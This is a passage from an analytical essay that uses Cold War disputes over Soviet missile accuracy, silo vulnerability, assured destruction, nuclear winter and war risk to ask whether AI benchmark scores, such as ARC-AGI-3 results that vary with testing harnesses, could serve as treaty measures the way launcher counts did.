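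1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²)

where *R* is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the blast still destroys the silo. When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance is one half. When it is twice the CEP, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent.

The lethal radius depends on the warhead's yield and the silo's hardness, which is the pressure the silo can withstand, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). Analysts generally credited the silos of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, with about 2,000 psi. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) states that half a megaton produces this pressure out to roughly 300 metres. A formula based on nuclear tests, which the physicist David Hafemeister reproduces in *Science and society test VIII*, gives nearly the same distance. With the yield *Y* in megatons and the distance *r* in nautical miles, the pressure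 in psi is 14.7*Y*/*r*³ + 12.8√(*Y*/*r*³). For half a megaton and 2,000 psi, *r* is 0.158 nautical miles, or 293 metres.

Bunn and Tsipis calculate the effect of an attack by missiles with a CEP of 250 metres. Since (300/250)² is 1.44, one warhead has a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo. The chance that two independent warheads both fail is 0.37², or about 14 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 86 per cent. If only three-quarters of the missiles work properly, the chance with two warheads falls to 72 per cent, close to the figure the American Joint Chiefs of Staff were giving at the time.

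Accuracy matters much more than yield here. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so halving the typical miss distance (CEP) helps an attacker as much as making the warhead eight times larger. Hafemeister estimates that American missiles became about 20 times more accurate between 1954 and 1970. With that improvement, the United States could have cut its yields by a factor of 8,000 and kept the same chance of destroying a target. It cut them by a factor of only about 100, so its missiles became much more likely to destroy hardened silos.

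MIRVs made this more alarming. When each missile carried one warhead, an attacker had to use up more missiles than it could destroy. A missile with ten warheads could in principle attack five silos twice each. In the late 1970s Americans often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs with only 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. At ten warheads each, those 210 missiles would carry 2,100 warheads, enough to aim two at almost every one of the 1,054 American silos. But the 90 per cent estimate depended on the missiles' accuracy, which satellite photographs of their silos don't show.

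### Team B and the window of vulnerability

In 1974, when the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVed ICBMs, the American intelligence agencies agreed that the CEP of these missiles was no better than about 470 metres. They thought the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might achieve 280 metres. By these estimates, the Soviet Union could not seriously threaten the American silos until the mid-to-late 1980s.

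Critics of arms control thought the agencies were complacent. In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts examine the secret evidence and write a competing assessment. Separate panels studied Soviet air defence, the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, and Soviet objectives. The name Team B came to refer mainly to the panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its members included William Van Cleave, who had attacked SALT I before the Senate, and Paul Nitze was an adviser. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

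The agencies at first contested the findings on accuracy, but in the National Intelligence Estimates after 1976 they generally assumed a CEP of about 400 metres. Podvig considers this a small change by itself, which seems right, because at 400 metres a half-megaton warhead still has only about a one-in-three chance of destroying a Minuteman silo. The agencies changed their estimates of Soviet intentions more, stating in a later estimate that the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

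In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its new missiles. American analysts apparently took these for the more accurate generation they had expected several years later, and they credited them with a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. Bunn and Tsipis trace the phrase "window of vulnerability" to these tests. The window was supposed to open in the early 1980s, when the improved missiles would be ready, and close later in the decade, when the United States would have new missiles of its own. In a 1981 estimate, the agencies judged that two warheads per silo would already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman force, and about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s.

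In this scenario, American submarines and many bombers would survive the attack and could still devastate Soviet cities. But the submarine missiles of the time were too inaccurate to destroy silos, and bombers would take hours to arrive. The president would therefore have to either do nothing or attack Soviet cities, which would invite the destruction of American cities in return. Believers in the window thought the Soviet Union could exploit this without firing a missile, by taking more risks in other disputes.

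Many Americans with access to the same count of Soviet missiles didn't accept this. According to the Pentagon history, when officials were preparing for SALT II in 1972, the Air Force considered the vulnerability of Minuteman "grossly overdrawn". The Air Force had given the highest estimates of Soviet missiles during the missile gap, but Minuteman was its own weapon, and it may have been less willing to publicize a threat that made Minuteman look obsolete. The Joint Chiefs thought a first strike extremely unlikely, while the office of the secretary of defense argued that the problem could be solved only if the Soviet Union accepted limits on accuracy.

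### What the Soviet tests showed

Podvig's main source is the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee from 1974 to 1990. They contain test results and technical data that Western analysts had had to estimate. The first Soviet MIRVed missiles had a CEP of 650 to 700 metres, so the agencies' original figure of 470 metres already overstated their accuracy, and the revision after Team B overstated it further. Soviet planners estimated a CEP of 350 to 400 metres for the improved versions. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1983, and it deployed them from 1988.

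The formula shows how much this difference mattered. The table's figures are for a hypothetical attack on 1,000 silos by half-megaton warheads with a lethal radius of 300 metres.

| CEP | Where the figure comes from | Silos destroyed, one warhead each | Silos destroyed, two warheads each | Silos left after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | US estimate, best accuracy | 72% | 92% | about 75 |
| 280 m | US estimate, worst accuracy | 55% | 80% | about 205 |
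| 350 m | Soviet planners, best accuracy | 40% | 64% | about 360 |
| 400 m | Soviet planners, worst accuracy | 32% | 54% | about 460 |

About six times as many missiles survive under the worst Soviet estimate as under the best American one, although every row has the same number of launchers and warheads. The exact lethal radius makes little difference. At a radius of 310 metres, about 65 silos would survive at the smallest CEP and about 435 at the largest.

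The calculation favours the attacker by assuming that every missile works. If a quarter of them fail, about 210 silos survive at 220 metres and about 575 at 400 metres. It also assumes that the first explosion over a silo does not destroy the second warhead on its way in, an effect analysts call fratricide. The Congressional Budget Office thought an attacker might manage only one explosion per silo, in which case the second warhead would be useful only if the first failed.

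The formula also assumes that the warheads scatter around the silo itself, but an error in the map of the Earth's gravity, or a wind over the target, could shift a whole group of them the same way. Bunn and Tsipis stress that tests over the usual ranges can't rule this out, and that a government deciding whether to attack would care about the worst plausible result as well as the average. American analysts, who had to plan for the defence, were usually calculating something close to the worst case for the United States. The formula doesn't account for the United States launching its missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived.

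Podvig's model assumes silos hardened to 1,500 psi, missiles that work 85 per cent of the time and the actual mix of Soviet missiles in each year. When he puts the American assumptions about accuracy and yield into it, he gets the American results, so the error seems to have been in the inputs. With the Soviet data, the model shows that the Soviet force barely reached the capability in 1991 that American intelligence had reported in 1981. Podvig also writes that the Soviet Union "never" had the capability to destroy most of the Minuteman force. That is hard to reconcile with the 1991 result, but it fairly describes the years when the window was supposed to be open.

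The Soviet figures have weaknesses too. Soviet engineers recorded the maximum error, which Podvig converts to a CEP by dividing by 2.3 and rounding. The missiles in the tests flew about 6,300 kilometres, while an attack on the United States would have required 8,000 to 9,000. The greater distance would probably have made them less accurate, so correcting for it is unlikely to bring the Soviet figures closer to the American estimates. American analysts also raised their estimate of the SS-19's CEP in 1985, from about 220 to about 390 metres.

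American estimates of the hardness of Soviet silos were too high, running to 5,000 psi and even to 15,000–25,000. According to the Kataev papers, fewer than a quarter of the silos could withstand 1,500 psi in 1979, and about 40 per cent could withstand no more than 150. American intelligence estimated in 1978 that about 650 Soviet ICBMs could survive an American first strike, but Podvig puts the number available for retaliation at about 300. The Americans therefore underestimated the vulnerability of Soviet silos at a time when they were worrying too much about their own.

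### What the Soviet Union intended

Team B could be wrong about accuracy and still right about Soviet aims. The CIA partly shared its view of Soviet military doctrine. In the month before Team B reported, the CIA wrote that Soviet leaders wanted a force that could "fight and win" if deterrence failed, although it also called deterrence one of those leaders' primary objectives. The Soviet build-up was also real. By 1978–79 the Soviet Union had almost 500 ICBMs with multiple warheads, carrying more than 3,000 warheads in total, and the improved missiles were almost twice as accurate as the first MIRVed ones. Pipes argued that a country does not need accurate, high-yield warheads to threaten cities, so the Soviet Union must have wanted them to attack silos.

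The same weapon can serve several purposes, which complicates this argument. The CIA admitted that it did not know why the Soviet Union had built the SS-9, the very large missile that preceded the SS-18. Its large warhead might have been meant to destroy silos, to make up for poor accuracy or to match a large American missile. Evidence of Soviet doctrine also mostly shows planning to win a war that has started, which is different from wanting to start one.

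Podvig finds that the Soviet programme grew out of an argument in Moscow in the late 1960s and early 1970s, which participants called the "small civil war". The Soviet missiles of the 1960s stood in weak silos and would probably not have survived an attack, so they were useful mainly for striking first. The winning side wanted missiles in stronger silos that could retaliate. Soviet engineers then spent heavily on helping missiles survive an attack. They designed guidance systems that allowed a launch within about three minutes of an attack on the silo, tested electronics against radiation, and worked on mobile missiles despite repeated setbacks. They also developed a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy, but the government shelved it in 1980, which it probably would not have done if it had been seeking a first strike.

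Soviet warhead plans were also steadier than the Americans supposed. The Soviet military wanted 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and intended to stay at that level. In 1981–82 American intelligence predicted about 10,000 by 1988, assuming the Soviet Union would not comply with SALT II. Podvig attributes the choice of three different MIRVed missiles largely to the need to satisfy rival design bureaus and save money on silos.

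This evidence is stronger on accuracy than on intentions. Engineers measured and recorded CEPs, but one adviser's papers cannot rule out ambitions that Soviet leaders discussed elsewhere. Podvig concedes that improvements in quality are harder to interpret than the growth in numbers, and does not claim that the Soviet programmes were benign. Still, senior Soviet officers gave a similar account in interviews after the Cold War, and the spending is consistent with it, so the case that the Soviet Union was preparing a first strike now looks weak.

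### How long the count was a good guide

Launcher counts were once more informative. Hafemeister recalls President Johnson saying in 1967 that the money spent on space had been worth it because "I know how many missiles the enemy has". At that time Soviet ICBMs carried one warhead each and were too inaccurate to threaten many silos, so the number of missiles gave a fair idea of how many targets they could hit. A correct count also protected the United States from another missile gap scare. Premise 2 was therefore roughly true of ICBMs in the late 1960s, at least for their military capability. It became much less true as both sides added warheads and improved accuracy. By 1979, when the two governments signed a common table, its launcher figures were a poor measure of the threat.

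Washington and Moscow agreed on the count but disagreed about the danger, and Washington was itself divided over it. The Soviet Union denied that it was seeking a first-strike capability, but this had almost no effect on the American debate, because American officials had no reason to trust the denials and Soviet officials were not going to hand over their test results. Fear of a Soviet first strike helped to justify the MX and Trident II missiles, both of which could destroy Soviet silos. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft found a disarming Soviet attack virtually impossible and recommended putting the MX in the existing Minuteman silos, even though these were the silos said to be vulnerable.

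The agreed rules may still have limited the danger. According to the Kataev papers, Soviet designers had considered loading as many as 38 warheads on the improved SS-18. At that loading, the 308 missiles of that type would have carried about 11,700 warheads instead of about 3,000, with no extra launchers. SALT II prohibited adding warheads to existing types of missile, and the Soviet Union dropped the idea. Podvig cautions that it may have done so because the design was impractical. If the treaty was the reason, the two governments prevented a large increase in the threat to American silos while they still disagreed about its size.

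## What a nuclear war would do, and how likely it was

An error of 100 metres in a missile's estimated accuracy could decide whether an American planner expected a silo to survive. For a city it made almost no difference, because a one-megaton warhead that missed its aiming point by 100 metres would still destroy nearly the same area. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Senate, similarly noted that small errors about Soviet yield or accuracy mattered little compared with the much larger uncertainty about how many civilians would die. Cities also can't be moved or hidden. Leitenberg (2026) describes them as a more or less constant set of targets, so without active defences it is fairly easy to work out how many weapons would destroy them.

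The superpowers could therefore have agreed on what a war would do to their cities while disagreeing on what it would do to their silos. It also matters for premise 2 whether they learned the effect on cities by counting weapons.

### How both governments learned what the weapons did

*The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) reports that two bombs killed more than 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945. Everyone could see that toll, but it was hard to generalize to other cities. SCOPE, an international scientific study of the 1980s, notes that neither city sounded an air-raid alert, many people were outdoors or in light wooden houses, and Hiroshima's flat ground gave almost no protection.

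The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, showed that the danger extended far beyond the blast. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that year. Scientists in Japan analysed the ash from the boat, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, in Britain, used their results to work out how the secret bomb got most of its energy. In February 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the fallout had endangered life over about 7,000 square miles.

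Governments also photographed their tests, and the physics was the same in both countries. The American government sold a handbook of weapons effects to the public, and a Soviet military publisher issued it in Russian. In 1963, Time's *Defense*, an article on the Senate's test-ban hearings, reported that fallout from one 24-megaton bomb might kill people more than 350 miles away.

Soviet leaders drew similar conclusions, though not always publicly. In March 1954 the Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. His colleagues made him retract this. But that spring Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet bomb programme, and other physicists secretly told the leadership that about a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, according to the American record, Marshal Zhukov told President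 Eisenhower that if each side dropped 300 or 400 bombs, nobody could say what would happen to the atmosphere.

This is close to the mutual knowledge that premise 3 requires, at least about the effects of a nuclear war. The two governments reached it by watching nuclear explosions and doing physics, years before they agreed on a missile count.

### Assured destruction

Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted to know how many weapons were enough. His main standard was assured destruction, the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after it had struck first. In November 1962 he told President Kennedy that nobody could say precisely how much destruction this required, but suggested a quarter of the Soviet population and more than two-thirds of its industry. The Pentagon later settled on 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry.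 Two of its former officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, called this a "judgment" in a passage that the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces.

In December 1964 McNamara gave President Johnson the estimates below, which McKinzie and colleagues reprint. The estimates assume that Soviet citizens have little protection from fallout. The last column is calculated from the others.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths added by each extra warhead |
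|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | about 38,000 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | about 23,000 |

(For warheads of other sizes, the first column stands for equivalent megatons.)

The curve flattens because the attacker runs out of large cities. The first warheads fall on Moscow, Leningrad and other cities with dense populations and industry. Later ones fall on smaller and smaller towns, each still requiring a whole warhead, and beyond about 850 warheads the targets have fewer than 20,000 inhabitants. McNamara's figures for a Soviet attack on the United States follow the same pattern. A hundred ten-megaton warheads would kill 88 million Americans, and 800 would kill 164 million.

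The curve for industry bends clearly at 400 warheads, and doubling the attack to 800 destroys only another 3 per cent of industry. The curve for deaths bends more gradually. The same doubling kills another 26 million people, about as many as the Soviet Union lost in the Second World War. McNamara still called 400 warheads enough because they met his standard.

A disputed launcher count mattered much more when the Soviet Union had few launchers. In 1961 it had four ICBM launchers, but the US Air Force believed it had at least 120. At such low numbers, expected deaths rise steeply with each added launcher, so the difference between four and 120 could have meant tens of millions of American deaths. By 1979 the Soviet Union had 1,398, and a mistake of 100 would hardly have changed what a full attack could do to American cities.

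The number of warheads delivered mattered most, and it depended on how many missiles survived a first strike. Submarines largely ensured that many would. *The Effects of Nuclear War* reports that each American Poseidon submarine missile carried up to ten 40-kiloton warheads, or about 1.2 equivalent megatons in total. Even if the Soviet Union had destroyed every American silo and bomber in 1978, American submarines could have delivered about 290 equivalent megatons, assuming that half of their 496 multiple-warhead missiles were at sea and all of those worked. By McNamara's table, that would have killed between 46 and 68 million people.

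The estimates shifted. McNamara's 1967 speech "Mutual Deterrence" put the toll from 400 warheads at over a third of the Soviet population. Enthoven and Smith put deaths from 100 warheads at 37 million, compared with 25 million in the 1964 table. McNamara gave many of these numbers to Congress in public, so Soviet officials could read them, but there is less evidence that they adopted the same standard. In his 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on missile defence, McNamara wrote that he believed the Soviet Union needed "essentially the same" deterrent, but this was an American belief about Soviet planning.

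The calculation did not determine the size of the American force either. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large. The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000.

### Existential deterrence and its critics

Bundy went much further than McNamara. In a 1969 article he wrote that political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as a disaster beyond history. In "The Bishops and the Bomb", an essay for The New York Review of Books in June 1983, he called the resulting caution existential deterrence. He argued that if each side has thermonuclear weapons that would survive an attack, uncertainty about what could happen deters both. Most changes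 in the number of weapons on either side, and most theories of how to fight a nuclear war, have little effect on that uncertainty.

If Bundy was right, the superpowers needed very little agreement on numbers. Each had to know that the other could still destroy some of its cities after suffering the worst possible attack. Both could know this while disagreeing about throw-weight, accuracy and the exact number of launchers.

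One answer from strategists who favoured counterforce, meaning attacks on the other side's weapons, was that a government with the better force could take more risks in a crisis. This was the argument behind the window of vulnerability. In 1956 Paul Nitze had compared nuclear weapons to queens in chess, which affect where the other pieces can safely move even if neither player uses them. Payne (2016) questions later proposals for fixed minimum forces, such as 311 weapons or 400 to 500. This objection has some merit, because a table of deaths doesn't show what a particular leader would find unacceptable.

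The critics also answered that more weapons could save lives by destroying enemy missiles before launch. McNamara at first partly agreed. In February 1964 he told Congress that a force built only to destroy cities would be "dangerously inadequate", and that larger forces would significantly reduce the damage to the United States and Western Europe (McNamara 1964, *Statement of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*). He also conceded that a nuclear exchange would do enormous damage to both sides, whatever force the United States could practicably build.

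His later figures make the second point look more important. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on the forces planned for 1968 to 1972, he estimated that a combined Soviet attack on American cities and military targets in 1971 would kill 30 to 45 per cent of Americans. If the United States struck first, it would still lose 28 per cent, or more than 50 million people. Relative numbers therefore affected how many people would die, but no president was likely to regard losing 28 per cent of the population as a victory.

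Supporters of limited strikes hoped for much lower death tolls. In 1974 Defense Secretary Schlesinger gave senators a Pentagon calculation that a Soviet attack on all 1,054 American ICBM silos would kill about 800,000 civilians if the public had and used extensive civil defence. Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* describes the senators' doubts about an earlier, even lower estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment later estimated that such an attack might kill up to about 20 million people, mainly through fallout.

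### The deaths that planners left out

American estimates for an all-out war also varied widely. The Joint Chiefs told the Kennedy White House in 1961 that executing their war plan would kill about 600 million people, according to Daniel Ellsberg, then a Pentagon consultant. Burr (2023) found another declassified estimate of 212 million deaths. Much of the gap exists because Ellsberg's figure included deaths in allied and neutral countries, while the other covered mainly the Soviet Union and China.

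Planners also left out most deaths from fire. Lynn Eden, a Stanford scholar, found that the Air Force learned to predict blast very well but for decades did not learn comparably about fire. According to the Belfer Center's *Whole World on Fire*, a summary of her book, she traces this to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing, which focused attention on blast damage to particular targets. As a result, she argues, the government underestimated what each weapon would do and built far more warheads than its own plans required. Stanford FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes her as writing that a firestorm "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage".

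In his review of *Whole World on Fire*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) objects that Eden's opening example is a bomb exploding at ground level, which reduces blast damage, whereas planners would normally choose an explosion in the air. He also sees no conspiracy to hide fire damage, since nobody could compute mass fires reliably before the 1980s. But Eden's argument about what organisations learn doesn't need a conspiracy, and Zimmerman accepts that planners chose weapons by their blast.

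McKinzie and colleagues give figures for an airburst that avoid his objection about altitude. For a 475-kiloton warhead, they expect mass fires out to about 9 kilometres, and severe blast damage out to 4.5 kilometres for low brick buildings and 2.1 kilometres for ordinary concrete-framed ones. The fire reaches two to four times as far as the blast damage, which is consistent with Eden's range. But the fire model came from Theodore Postol, who worked with Eden on part of her book, so the figures don't independently confirm hers.

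The choice of model makes a large difference to the death toll. McKinzie and colleagues simulated an attack on Russian cities by the 192 warheads of one American Trident submarine, all exploding in the air:

| Method | Deaths in Russia (millions) |
|---|---|
| Blast, with everyone in reinforced-concrete buildings | 17.6 |
| Standard blast model | 34.9 |
| Mass fires | 54.3 |

The number of warheads is the same in each row. If the fire model is right, assured destruction needed far fewer than 400 equivalent megatons. McKinzie and colleagues count everyone within 9 kilometres of an explosion as dead and find that 51 such warheads, about 31 equivalent megatons, would kill a quarter of Russia's 1999 population, or 38 million people. In McNamara's table, that many deaths require about 160 equivalent megatons. The comparison is rough because the populations differ, but planners may have greatly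 overestimated the megatonnage at which the death toll begins to level off.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* arguing that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the Northern Hemisphere. In many of their simulated wars of several thousand megatons, temperatures over land fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons could have serious effects if used on cities. Sagan suggested elsewhere that the danger might begin at about 500 to 2,000 warheads, far fewer than either superpower had.

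If this was right, a successful first strike could ruin the attacker's own country even if nobody retaliated. Numbers above 400 would also matter again, since arsenals below the threshold might be much safer for everyone. But nobody knew where the threshold was or whether it was sharp.

Soviet scientists took part from the start. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences ran similar smoke scenarios in a three-dimensional climate model and also found severe cooling. Scientists in Washington and Moscow discussed the results by satellite link in the autumn of 1983. The Soviet model was a crude one derived from an American model, and it used American assumptions about smoke, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. SCOPE then brought together about 300 scientists from more than 30 countries, including both superpowers. They concluded that lost harvests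 could kill more people than the explosions.

The main difficulty was estimating how much smoke a war would produce. In 1985 the US National Research Council used a baseline of 180 million tonnes for a large war, with a plausible range from 20 to 650 million. The first American model also lacked oceans, which store heat and moderate the cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder effects. They thought the most apocalyptic predictions were very improbable. Some people began to speak of a nuclear autumn rather than a nuclear winter.

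Later modelling has not ended the dispute. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov, by then working in the United States, calculated that 150 million tonnes of smoke would cool the world by an average of 7 to 8 °C and that the effects would last for years. In 2018 a Los Alamos group led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and his colleagues replied that Reisner's group had assumed too little fuel. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, roughly fifty times the 94 million deaths in McNamara's table for 800 warheads.

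Mikhail Gorbachev later said that warnings from Russian and American scientists about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Their shared research may have encouraged restraint before it produced a reliable estimate, though a leader's recollection years later is weak evidence that it did. In its 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that severe cooling was possible but still concluded that the United States should continue to modernise its forces and develop missile defences.

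### The odds of war

No evidence comparable to Hiroshima showed how likely a nuclear war was. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy said after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 that the odds of war had been between one in three and even. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites the lower figure as a sign of how strongly leaders believed in the danger, and argues that this belief made states willing to accept intrusive inspections. Bundy, who had sat in the same meetings as Kennedy, later thought that the risk of escalation to nuclear war might have been as large as 1 in 100, which he still considered far too high. Kennedy and Bundy were judging slightly different events, but their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 30.

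Neither had all the relevant facts at the time. The Soviet Union had short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba as well as the missiles the Americans had photographed, and McNamara learned this only decades later.

McNamara described likelihoods to Johnson in words rather than numbers. He called a surprise attack in normal times "especially unlikely" and thought war was more likely to grow out of a crisis or a smaller war. Most published estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war are more recent, and their methods vary.

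The engineer Martin Hellman multiplied a chain of estimates in 2008. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the one over Cuba, or 0.06 a year, and assumed that a third of such events lead to one. He then gave each of the last two steps, from crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon and from first use to full-scale war, a probability between 0.1 and 0.5:

0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005 a year

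History supplies only the first number and part of the second. The last two are judgments, and they account for the whole 25-fold range.

Surveys ask people to estimate the probability directly, without working through the chain. In Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey, security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29 per cent on average. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5 per cent and the forecasters' was 1 per cent. The table converts these answers to annual rates by assuming the risk is the same every year.

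| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war growing out of a crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Lugar's experts | Any nuclear attack, including by terrorists | about 3.4% |
| Institute's experts | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.24% |
| Institute's forecasters | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |

The highest figure is about 170 times the lowest. Some of that spread arises because the estimates cover different events, but the last two rows concern the same event and still differ by a factor of five. The historical record can't show which estimate is right. If the annual risk had been 1 per cent since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 46 per cent. At 0.02 per cent it would have been about 98 per cent, so the absence of a nuclear war isn't very surprising at either rate.

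American and Soviet leaders also misread each other's fears. In the early 1980s the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and in November 1983 some Soviet forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and thought the agencies had been too confident. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, but the two governments evidently didn't agree on how likely a nuclear war was.

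The superpowers never agreed on the size of the danger, if that means the probability of war multiplied by the number of deaths. Even using only Hellman's range for the probability and the three death tolls from one submarine, the result runs from about 3,500 to about 270,000 expected deaths a year. The superpowers did agree that the effect of a war would at least be intolerable for both of them. Counting weapons helped to establish this only while one side might still have had too few to do such damage.

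President Reagan and Gorbachev stated that agreement at Geneva in November 1985, declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They still disagreed about what made war more likely. Reagan believed his planned missile defences would reduce the danger, while Gorbachev believed they would increase it. Their talks in Reykjavik the following year on deep cuts in nuclear weapons broke down over that question.

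## Tests of AI capability

Premise 4 holds that no measure of AI serves the purpose that launcher counts served. Benchmark scores are the best-known candidates, and a comparison from November 2026 shows why people distrust them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the same setup, about nine points below Fable, but 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

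### How testers make a score

Testers choose the tasks, word the prompt and grade the answers. They also decide which tools the model may use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. Any of these choices can change the score.

Allowing more attempts raises a model's expected score. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task 30 per cent of the time. If testers allow five independent attempts and count the task as solved when any one succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Scores also vary by chance. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a model that scores 70 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a single run can't reliably distinguish it from a model that scores 75 per cent.

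Some AI tests measure how efficiently a model solves a problem as well as whether it solves it. In ARC-AGI-3, the model sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the model's number of actions with a human baseline, and that 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Because the median excludes people who gave up, the baseline is somewhat stricter than ordinary human performance.

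The largest differences on this test came from the harness, the software that passes each task to the model and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for an earlier version of Astra, released in September 2026, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

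| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

One model has twelve scores, from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent. In the standard harness it did worse with a little reasoning than with none. The best run in the adapted harness cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

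Journalists widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8 per cent.

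Sol's low score was partly due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score roughly tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that made the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. On the public games, Sol scored 13 per cent in the official harness and 95 per cent in theirs, without retraining. They replayed any game that scored below 80, using more reasoning effort, and kept the better result, which accounts for some of the gain. A government that relied on the official scores in March 2026, or even in July, would have badly underestimated what existing models could do with better software.

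The choice of harness can also affect how far apart two competitors seem. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December Fable had scored 81.2 per cent on the standard harness and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8 per cent, a gap of about 31 points. The higher scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, presumably from adapted harnesses, are only 0.2 points apart, at 97.7 per cent for Fable and 97.5 per cent for Argon.

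### Whether a treaty could fix the setup

ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses because they measure different things. The standard one compares models under identical conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The standard harness is somewhat like the counting rules in SALT II and START I. Everyone can accept the result because everyone knows the procedure, even though the result may differ from what the model can do in practice.

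Rivals could write a standard harness into an agreement. But its scores would be well below a model's best, whereas START I counted the SS-18 as carrying ten warheads, which was close to the most it was likely to carry. A treaty about danger would have to use the best score anyone could get from a model, which nobody knows until someone has built the best harness for it.

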